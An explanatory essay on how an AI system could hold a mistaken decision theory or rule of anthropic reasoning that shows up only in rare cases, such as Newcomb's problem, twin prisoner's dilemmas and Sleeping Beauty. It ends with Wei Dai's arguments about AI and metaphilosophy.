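# Hidden errors in AI decision theory and anthropic reasoning that appear only in rare situations

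## Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and the theories that disagree about them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Anthropic reasoning is inference from the fact that one exists and from one's place among observers. Each field has rival theories that give the same answers in everyday cases, so an AI system can follow a mistaken one, be right about everything its developers check, and still be wrong about what people later trust it with. Such a mistake is a latent error, meaning a flawed principle of reasoning that changes behaviour only in rare cases. These include dealings with exact copies of oneself and with reliable predictors of one's choices. Humans hardly ever meet either, but in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) expect AI systems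 to meet them often, because other agents can duplicate or inspect a system's source code or its weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves).

### Three ways to value an act

Most decision theories start from expected value. To calculate it, an agent lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the value of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and adds up the results. Suppose a driver can choose between a motorway, which takes 30 minutes on a clear day and 90 in a jam, and a back road that always takes 50. If the chance of a jam is one in four, the motorway takes 45 minutes on average and is the better choice. The driver's choice neither causes a jam nor is evidence of one. The theories disagree about cases where a choice is evidence of something it cannot cause, because it is then unclear which probability to use.

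Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Divide the possibilities into states s that the act cannot influence, and write U(a, s) for the value of the outcome when one does act a in state s:

CDT: value of a = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Σ is the sum over all the states. P(s) is the agent's probability for state s and is the same for every act. The philosopher David Lewis held in 1981 that the sum must use unconditional credences, where a credence is a degree of belief. Neal (2026) quotes him in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* to show that a follower of CDT can know that act and state are correlated and still leave that knowledge out of the sum.

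Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act on condition of which the expected outcome is best. The probability of a state can now differ from act to act, since doing the act may be evidence about the state:

EDT: value of a = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of s given that one does a. MacDermott and colleagues sum up EDT as choosing the act with the best "news value".

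Functional decision theory (FDT) is more recent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should choose as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure:

FDT: value of a = Σ P(s | do(my procedure outputs a)) × U(a, s)

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which sets one variable to a value, recomputes everything that depends on it and leaves the rest alone. In CDT the agent intervenes on a physical act, and in FDT on the output of a mathematical function. That output may appear in several places at once, just as every working calculator gives the same answer to 6288 + 1048. FDT therefore needs a map of everything that depends on the function's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to construct one in general. It also needs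 a way to reason about what would follow if a fixed function returned a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already studied you and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology.

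Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A follower of EDT calculates the expected value of each act using the probabilities conditional on that act. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

A follower of CDT notes that the $1,000,000 is either already in the box or not. If p is her probability that it is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. She knows that the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and that she will almost certainly leave with only $1,000. Nozick stressed this point in a reply to readers, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974). Defenders of two-boxing expect to end up with $1,000 and still think two-boxing is the best choice, because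 one-boxing would have left them with nothing.

A follower of FDT reasons that the predictor must have used some model of how she decides. When she imagines her procedure returning "one box", she imagines the model returning it too, so the box is 99% likely to be full. Her expected payoffs are the same $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box.

EDT and FDT recommend different acts when the correlation has some other source. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under EDT, she should abstain if smoking would raise her estimate of the chance of cancer by more than one in a thousand. Agents who follow CDT or FDT smoke, because smoking doesn't affect the lesion and the lesion doesn't contain a model of the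 agent. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion from giving in to it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that versions of EDT built on this reply do smoke. These versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Newcomb's problem does not need a near-perfect predictor. With these sums of money, the EDT formula favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, barely better than chance. A Newcomb-like problem is any problem in which the choice is correlated with the payoff by some route other than its causal effects. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems*, an entry in an online reference work, names voting as perhaps the most realistic case, since many people similar to the voter are deciding in a similar way.

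People still disagree about which answer is right. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, and most of the rest rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent. Neal writes that fifty-seven years of debate had produced no consensus.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Replace the predictor with a copy. You and an exact duplicate of you sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each of you must cooperate or defect. The payoffs are:

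| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | +1 each | −1 for you, +2 for the twin |
| **You defect** | +2 for you, −1 for the twin | 0 each |

Let p be your probability that the twin cooperates. By the CDT formula, cooperating is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2p, so defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever p is. Two followers of CDT therefore both defect and get 0 each, whereas two cooperators would get 1 each.

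A follower of EDT decides by q, the probability that the twin makes the same choice she does. Cooperating has an expected payoff of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 and defecting has one of 2(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 3/4. With an exact duplicate q is close to 1, so she cooperates. A follower of FDT also cooperates, because both players run the same procedure and each gets +1 if it returns "cooperate" and 0 if it returns "defect". If she faced a stranger who merely tends to choose as she does, she would first have to ask why their choices match, because she gives weight to a shared way of reasoning but not to a mere statistical link.

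In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. Newcomb's problem is hard because the million depends on something that could serve as a prediction of your choice but that your choice cannot affect. It makes no difference whether the prediction comes before, during or after the choice. The best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch it, and a fellow prisoner is a replica of sorts, though often a poor one. Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the two prisoners are, for the same reason that he would have taken both boxes. He also rejected the objection that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to teach anything, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

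In acausal bargaining, agents who cannot communicate make deals by acting on predictions of each other or on their similarity. Two civilisations too far apart ever to exchange a signal might each do something the other values because each expects the other to reason as it does, much as two calculators at opposite ends of the universe would give the same answer to the same sum (an image from Yudkowsky and Soares).

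### Choosing a policy before the evidence comes in

Followers of CDT and EDT take in their evidence before choosing. The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case shows how this can leave them worse off. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying about it. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

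Once in the city, the agent has nothing to gain by paying, so a follower of CDT refuses. A follower of EDT also refuses, because she already knows she is safe and parting with $1,000 would only be bad news. Both can foresee in the desert that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. If the driver errs one time in a hundred in either direction, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) and a policy of refusing costs $990,000.

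An updateless agent pays the driver. She follows the policy that looked best before she saw her present evidence, where a policy is a plan that fixes an act for each thing she might observe. Philosophers call a judgement from that earlier standpoint *ex ante*. The drawback of being updateless is that the agent will sometimes do what she can see is worse for her now. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, for example, both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the $1 million, which the predictor put there only if she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000, while followers of CDT and EDT take it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people want to pay the driver and also want to take both transparent boxes, though the two problems have the same structure. They defend paying the driver and leaving the $1,000.

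FDT as they present it is updateless in these cases, and in their preferred version the agent compares whole policies. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent picks a decision rule instead of a single act, and she traces logical dependence instead of physical causes.

### Sleeping Beauty

Neal argues that a predictor could come close to perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a participant facing the boxes cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the million to be there. A follower of CDT who cares about what the person outside receives should therefore take one box if her chance of being the simulation is above about one in a thousand. No decision theory can supply that chance, because it is a question about her own place among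 observers.

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) presents the best-known puzzle of this kind. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

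Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing that bears on the coin when she wakes.

Thirders answer 1/3. Run the experiment 100 times, and about 50 heads tosses will produce 50 wakings while about 50 tails tosses produce 100. One waking in three follows heads. Elga, who defends 1/3, also gives an argument that needs no repetition:

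1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it Monday rather than Tuesday. So "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally probable.
2. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking, since they need the result only to decide about Tuesday. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would then be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had yet tossed, and should give heads 1/2. So "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" are equally probable.
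3. All three possibilities are therefore equally probable, and each has probability 1/3.

Lewis defended the halfer view in a 2001 reply, accepting Elga's first step and rejecting the second. If heads has probability 1/2 when Beauty wakes, the two tails wakings have probability 1/4 each. Learning that it is Monday rules out the Tuesday waking, so her credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. Lewis accepted this result, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Elga's view is odd too, because Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight, although she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be and could have foreseen the change on Sunday.

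Offering Beauty bets does not settle the matter, because her break-even price depends on how many of her purchases count. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she buys one at every waking, she breaks even in the long run at 33 cents, because she pays twice whenever the coin lands tails. If only one purchase per experiment counts, she breaks even at 50 cents. Tarłowski (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains*, similarly describes halfers as counting experiments and thirders as counting wakings. He proves that the share of heads wakings in an endless series tends to 1/3, but denies that this figure applies to a single run, and leans towards 1/2.

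### Two rules for counting observers

The halfer and thirder answers correspond to two general rules, which Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, named and set out. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in a chosen class, the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one reasons as if one were a random draw from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more of them. For a hypothesis h with prior probability P(h):

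SSA: weight of h = P(h) × (observers with one's evidence, if h is true ÷ all observers in the class, if h is true)

SIA: weight of h = P(h) × (observers with one's evidence, if h is true)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns the weights into probabilities. Bostrom states SIA as an addition to SSA that raises the weight of each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it contains. Multiplying the share in the SSA formula by that number cancels the total number of observers and leaves the SIA formula.

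The rules agree when the number of observers is known. In one of Bostrom's examples a hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner with no other information should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell on either rule. The rules part in an example that he calls Incubator, where a coin toss decides how many observers there will be. On tails, a machine creates one man, with a black beard. On heads, it creates two, one with a black beard and one with a white. Each man wakes in the dark, knows the set-up and cannot see his beard. Later the lights come on, and you find that yours is black. Your credence that the machine created only one man should be:

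| | In the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **SIA** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the dark, everyone who exists has your evidence, so the share is 1 on both hypotheses and SSA leaves the coin at even odds. SIA doubles the weight of the two-man outcome. Seeing a black beard then halves that weight under either rule, since only one of the two men has one. If each of Beauty's wakings counts as an observer and learning that it is Monday replaces seeing the black beard, the SSA row gives Lewis's figures and the SIA row gives Elga's. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, takes Sleeping Beauty as arguably a reason to accept SIA. Bostrom finds SIA implausible, though he notes that accepting it would defeat the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity is likely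 to end sooner than we would otherwise think.

SSA has its own difficulty, the choice of reference class. Suppose that in Incubator you count only men with black beards as members of your class. Once the lights are on, the share is 1 on both hypotheses, and your credence in the one-man outcome is 1/2 instead of 2/3. SSA doesn't specify whether the class should include all observers, all intelligent ones or some narrower group. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice doesn't affect substantive conclusions so long as the class is large enough for the question. Their rule multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of being that person among all observers. In their simplest example, it gives the same fraction as SSA. Neal's 2006 rule uses only the probability that someone with your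 memories exists, and they say it often agrees with SSA and SIA taken together.

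## Why ordinary tasks do not reveal a mistaken theory

The formulas for CDT and EDT differ only in the probability of a state, which is P(s) in CDT and P(s | a) in EDT. If an act provides no evidence about any state that affects the outcome, P(s | a) = P(s) for every such state, and both formulas give the act the same expected utility. This is true for the driver choosing between the motorway and the back road, so nobody could learn which theory she follows by watching her drive to work, even for years.

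### Correlations that leave the choice unchanged

Acts and states are often correlated in daily life, but usually because of something the agent already knows. For example, people carry umbrellas more often on wet days because they have read the forecast. According to *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), an act is informative about a hidden state under EDT when the act is more likely in some hidden states than in others. Someone who has read a forecast of rain is equally likely to take her umbrella whether or not the forecast is right, so she learns nothing more about the weather from taking it.

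Other correlations exist because the act changes the state. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is 90% likely to pass an exam if she studies and 20% likely if she doesn't. Studying is strong evidence that she will pass, and a follower of CDT gives it the same weight because studying also causes her to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says, "Often efficacy and auspiciousness go hand in hand". An act that causes a good result is normally also evidence that the result will happen.

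The theories can therefore give different recommendations only if the act and the state are connected in a way that the act does not cause and the agent's other knowledge does not account for. The connection may come from a common cause, like the lesion in the smoking problem. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats that problem as a standard case of what statisticians call confounding. The connection may also come from a predictor or a copy of the agent.

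Even then, the correlation may be too weak to change the choice. Suppose a good state is worth M more to the agent than a bad one, whatever she does, and a tempting act gains her T in either state. Under CDT she takes the tempting act. Under EDT she gives it up only if

M × (P(good state | give it up) − P(good state | take it)) > T

so the gap between the two probabilities must exceed T/M. In Newcomb's problem M is the prize in the opaque box and T is the sure sum in the transparent one. If the predictor is right with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p given one-boxing and 1 − p given two-boxing. The gap is 2p − 1, and EDT recommends one box only if

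p > 1/2 + T/(2M)

| Prize M | Sure sum T | Accuracy above which EDT takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.5005 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 0.55 |
| $1,001 | $1,000 | about 0.9995 |

The same formula gives a threshold of 3/4 in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the twin's cooperation is worth 2 to you and your own defection gains you 1. Researchers have also put the version in the last row of the table to language models. In that version, a follower of EDT facing a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does, so her answer would not reveal which theory she holds.

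A predictor's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that EDT and CDT will disagree either. Neal discusses a story about a game-show oracle who is right 99% of the time and who asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy student. The contestant knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She learns nothing new about the box from her choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

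Philosophers disagree about how often people face real Newcomb-like problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls realistic versions plentiful and cites medical cases and prisoner's dilemmas between people who think alike. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who held that no real person has faced Newcomb's problem or ever will. The reply about the smoker's craving, which philosophers call the "tickle defence", gives Ahmed's view some support. It works well for cravings but less well for elections, where a voter who knows her own motives may still learn from her decision what similar people will do.

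Voting is another case in which the outcome may provide little evidence about which decision theory is right. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, your candidate's victory gives you 200 more units of utility than defeat, the act of voting lowers your utility by 1, and the chance that a single vote decides the election is about 1 in 10,000. Under CDT, the expected benefit of voting is about 0.02, which is less than 1, so you stay at home. But you also expect 1–2% of your candidate's supporters to decide as you do, for the same reasons. Under EDT, you should vote if the probability of victory given that you vote is more than 1/200 higher than the probability given that you don't. After the count you know who won, but not who would have won if you had decided differently, or whether you were entitled to count the other voters' choices along with your own.

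### Evidence that does not change the number of observers

Similarly, SSA and SIA agree when every hypothesis implies the same total number of observers, as in the case of the hundred prisoners. SSA then divides every weight by the same number, which cancels out when the weights are converted to probabilities.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 patients for a disease and is equally likely to have used a good batch of tests or a bad one. With the good batch, 100 patients would test positive. With the bad batch, 400 would, most of them wrongly. You are one of the patients, and you test positive. How likely is it that the batch was bad?

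| | Weight of good batch | Weight of bad batch | Probability of bad batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | 1/2 × 100/1,000 = 0.05 | 1/2 × 400/1,000 = 0.2 | 4/5 |
| **SIA** | 1/2 × 100 = 50 | 1/2 × 400 = 200 | 4/5 |

As long as the reference class is everyone alive, it would make no difference if the laboratory had used the bad batch on more patients than the good one, because neither hypothesis changes how many people there are.

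Evidence about one's own survival can be just as ordinary. The LessWrong forum post *anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* describes a traveller who knows that someone may have booby-trapped one of two roads through a wood. The traveller takes road A, comes out safely and learns that one road was trapped, so it must have been road B. The same reasoning would apply if the trap were non-lethal, such as a roadblock or a coat of pink paint. The post concludes that an agent with no duplicates should update on survival exactly as on any other observation. A system that diagnoses patients or forecasts demand can therefore follow either rule for years without the choice affecting any of its answers.

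### Two mistakes that cancel

Even a test on which the theories disagree can miss an agent's error if a second error offsets it. Suppose the researchers offer Sleeping Beauty the same bet at each waking. She wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses c dollars if it landed heads. On Sunday she can see that always accepting wins $2 on tails, because she wakes twice, and loses c dollars on heads. The expected value of this policy is 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × c, so she should plan to accept if c is below 2.

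On waking in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and a halfer gives it 1/2. A follower of CDT counts only the current bet. A follower of EDT takes her choice as evidence that she makes the same choice at the other waking, so she counts a win on tails as $2.

| | Value of accepting, judged on waking | Accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT thirder** | 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × c | c < 2 |
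| **EDT halfer** | 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × c | c < 2 |
| **EDT thirder** | 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × c | c < 4 |
| **CDT halfer** | 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × c | c < 1 |

The EDT thirder counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff, so she accepts the bet when c is 3 and loses an average of 50 cents per experiment. The CDT halfer doesn't count the second waking at all, so she refuses the bet when c is 1.5, even though a policy of accepting would earn her an average of 25 cents per experiment.

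The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer accept the same bets, although they disagree about both the probability of heads and how to choose. Rachael Briggs proved in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that in problems of this kind both are immune to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose her money whatever happens. The same pairing appears in work on games in which a player forgets earlier moves. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies one solution concept that combines EDT with a generalised form of halfing and another built on thirding.

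If CDT and thirding are both correct, the EDT halfer holds two mistaken principles but still has a perfect betting record. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains that from the CDT thirder's standpoint the EDT halfer's two mistakes "cancel each other out exactly". Correcting only one of them would do harm. If she came to believe that heads has probability 1/3, she would become an EDT thirder and start to lose money. Someone who accepts EDT and halfing can make the same diagnosis of the CDT thirder, and the bets don't show which of them is right. Philosophers still disagree about the probability of heads. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, uses principles that Lewis's followers accept to argue that Beauty's credence in heads must fall below 1/2 if she has been dreaming before she wakes.

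The two bettors who depart from the *ex ante* rule are open to Dutch books. The EDT thirder ends up 50 cents poorer however the coin lands if she takes the c = 3 bet at each waking and a fair bet on Sunday that wins $2.50 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails. Briggs constructed a Dutch book of this kind. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had published one against halfers in 2004. In his version, Beauty bets at even odds, staking 15 on tails on Sunday and 10 on heads at each waking. On heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way. A CDT halfer thinks each bet is fair, so she will accept it at slightly better odds. An EDT halfer refuses the waking bet, because she weighs a gain of 10 on heads against a loss of 20 on tails. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer view, repeats Briggs's point that only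 halfers who follow CDT are vulnerable, and argues that CDT is unsuitable for this problem.

Conitzer found that the EDT halfer's record depends on every waking looking the same. In Conitzer's variant Beauty wakes on both days, again forgetting Monday. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. She can buy two kinds of ticket:

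- On Sunday, a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin came up "grey".
- At each waking in a white or black room, a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite".

If she buys every ticket, she is certain to lose 2. She gets 22 − 24 = −2 in the "grey" case and −20 + 9 + 9 = −2 in the "opposite" case.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" now has probability 2/3. A follower of CDT values the ticket at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24. A follower of EDT reasons that she would surely choose the same way in a black room. She expects to gain 18 over both days with probability 2/3 and to lose 24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 4, so she buys. Her mistake, on Conitzer's account, is that she counts the black-room ticket where it wins and leaves it out where it loses. A black-room ticket loses only when a black Monday is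 followed by a grey Tuesday, which she can rule out because she has seen white walls. In the original problem this mistake does not show if she is a halfer, but it shows here because halfers and thirders have the same credences.

Beauty could escape the Dutch book by refusing to treat a choice in a white room as evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to a person on her right. The Dutch book also works without a drug that erases memories. Conitzer reworks it for two Beauties who think alike, wake in separate rooms and share a bank account. They lose money in the same way, though Conitzer concedes that a loss shared between two agents is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss to one.

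All these bettors try to maximise their expected winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects that aim because an agent who pursues it in repeated bets of this kind will stake everything each time and eventually go bankrupt. Abramowitz's Beauty instead tries to maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, staking a fraction b of it on tails at even odds each time she wakes. One heads experiment and one tails experiment together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is greatest when b is 1/3. She gets the same figure whether she plans on Sunday, when she considers heads and tails equally likely, or reasons on waking as a thirder. Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her long-run growth is immune to Dutch books, and constructs a Dutch book against a halfer who follows the same policy.

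This result appears to favor thirders only because Abramowitz's halfer judges each waking's bet on its own, as a follower of CDT would. If a bet multiplies her wealth by h on heads and by t on tails, the thirder accepts when h × t² is above 1. A halfer who assumes that she acts the same way at both wakings also squares t, because she bets twice on tails, so the two still accept the same bets under the new aim.

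### What a clean record proves

If an AI system has an error rate of r, the chance that it completes n tasks without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n tasks without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Ten million tasks without an error put the error rate below 3 in 10 million. Suppose each success is worth $10 and a single error, in the worst kind of case, would cost $10 billion. The expected loss on each future task could then be as high as $3,000 ($10 billion × 3/10,000,000). The true error rate may well be zero, but to show from the record alone that the expected loss is below the $10 gained on each task, the developers would need to put the error rate below one in a billion, which takes 3 billion tasks without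 an error.

The bound also assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones. Suppose none of the ten million tasks involved a copy, a predictor or a question about the number of observers. The record is then no evidence of how the system handles such cases, and the system might get every one of them wrong. If one future task in a thousand is of this kind, the overall error rate could be one in a thousand, more than 3,000 times the bound. MacDermott and colleagues expect dealings with duplicates and code inspectors to grow, which would change the mix in this way. Even if 30 of the ten million tasks had been of this kind and the system had handled them all correctly, its error rate on such tasks could still be about 10%, because only those 30 count as evidence about it.

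The rule also assumes that errors are independent, so that they occur one at a time and developers can respond to the first. But copies of one model share the same theory. If 10,000 copies face the same unfamiliar choice on the same afternoon, there may be no errors or 10,000, with no time to respond after the first. For the same reason, 10,000 error-free runs of one model on a single problem are closer to one test than to 10,000.

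### Losses that teach nothing

The rule of three applies only to errors that someone notices. Feedback may be missing in the rare cases because nobody observes the loss, because the loss falls on someone other than the agent, or because it follows a step that nobody can undo.

Missed opportunities are the clearest example of a loss that nobody observes. A trading partner who can read an AI agent's source code may see that the agent would break any promise nobody could force it to keep, so the partner may never make it an offer. The agent's records would then contain no failed deal for its developers to investigate. In anthropic cases, there may be nobody left to observe anything. *anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* dismisses Dutch book arguments about survival because in one branch no "you" exists to gain or lose.

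When a choice harms other people, the loss may be obvious to them. In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, a simulated participant who takes both boxes makes the person outside the simulation lose a million dollars, and the simulation may have ended before the box is opened. An AI system trained only on its own results would not learn from such a loss unless someone added the other person's result to its training.

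After an irreversible step, the agent may understand its loss perfectly but be unable to use the lesson. Parfit's hitchhiker knows exactly why the driver left her in the desert, but she will have no more experiences of that kind to learn from. She needed to find the fault in her theory before she reached the desert, when it had not yet harmed her.

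## The view that these errors must be dealt with before AI systems make irreversible choices

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued since at least 2010 that AI systems need sound philosophy before people rely on them for decisions about the long-term future. He worries about philosophical mistakes of every kind, including mistakes about ethics, but he came to this concern through anthropic reasoning and decision theory. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai recalls taking up probability puzzles about copying and forgetting at about 20, and decision theory at about 25. He and others made some progress on both but fully solved neither. By 35 he had moved on to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it.

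### A capable mind that cannot do philosophy

Philosophers have made progress, but nobody has a procedure that guarantees more. According to *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?*, a short summary of Dai's position, an AI system might hold a bad assumption about decision theory or infinity and still have enough practical intelligence to cause an existential disaster.

Dai describes such a mind in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). It maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and starts from a "universal prior", which spreads probability over all the computer programs that might have produced its observations and favours the shorter ones. A universe that no program can simulate therefore starts with probability zero. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes' rule is

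P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

so if P(h) is zero, P(h | e) is zero too, whatever the evidence. The agent might predict its surroundings well enough to build rockets and never discover that it lives in a universe of the kind it has ruled out. Dai also thinks that Bayesian updating is the wrong thing to do in some situations, as defenders of updateless choice do, and this agent could not discover that either.

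The example shows that a mind can be highly intelligent and unable to correct its own first principles, but not how likely engineers are to build one. Dai asked why humans, unlike his imagined agent, can notice flaws in their own theories, and he offered three possible answers. Almost every kind of mind may have this ability, with the utility maximiser a rare exception. Evolution may have produced it as a by-product of selecting for something else. Or humans may have been lucky. If the first answer is right, most AI systems would probably acquire the ability too, but Dai said he was not sure how to tell which answer is right. Today's language models, unlike his agent, also learn from a great deal of human philosophical writing. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* presents it as a real possibility that AI will be competent at philosophy by default, on the grounds that an AI can plausibly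 mimic whatever allows people to know philosophical truths.

Dai gave another reason for doubt in the discussion of his post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Developers may spend more on technical ability than on philosophical ability because customers will pay more for it. AI systems could then be weaker at philosophy, relative to their technical skill, than humans are. When Fin Moorhouse of Forethought interviewed Dai in June 2026, they discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

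### Five routes, and what could block them all

Dai sets out his argument in its general form in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. A good long-term future, he holds, depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He could think of three ways for that to happen, and other people had suggested two more:

1. People solve the important problems in advance and program in the answers.
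2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from humans or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before humanity colonises space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
5. AI systems stay corrigible, meaning that their users can correct them, and enough users care about philosophy to get the answers eventually, without a disaster in the meantime.

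Dai finds it hard to see the world taking any of these routes without something going wrong. But the difficulty of each route doesn't show that all five are likely to fail. If each had a one in five chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The argument therefore depends on the routes failing together. Dai names causes that could block several at once, such as competitive pressure and the difficulty of coordination, but doesn't estimate how strong they are.

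One reader called the list an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that if people have worked on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Another reader wondered whether a "pretty good" future might need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai granted "a significant chance that we could just get lucky". Perhaps nobody can influence larger or richer universes, for example, and so we would lose nothing by never working out how to. The second reader concluded that the argument gives people a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because they risk losing a great deal of value, but does not show that a fairly good future is out of reach without it. The argument does not seem to support a stronger conclusion than this.

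In the same discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that if a corrigible AI can help with philosophy, people should find metaphilosophy easier once they have one. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if humans have made little headway by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't be able to help much either. Shah saw no support for this. He argued that if the subject is hard for any mind, working on it today doesn't change that, and if it is hard only because humans haven't tried, an AI could try. They differ mainly on whether an AI with human-level skills would share the human weakness at philosophy, and neither had evidence that could settle it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has also argued that much of this work can wait.

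### Problems that leaders cannot see

A solvable problem can go unsolved because leaders don't know it exists. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. He expects leaders to delay releasing a system until the problems they can see are solved, but then to release it even if illegible ones remain. A mistaken decision theory may well be illegible, since ordinary tasks don't reveal it.

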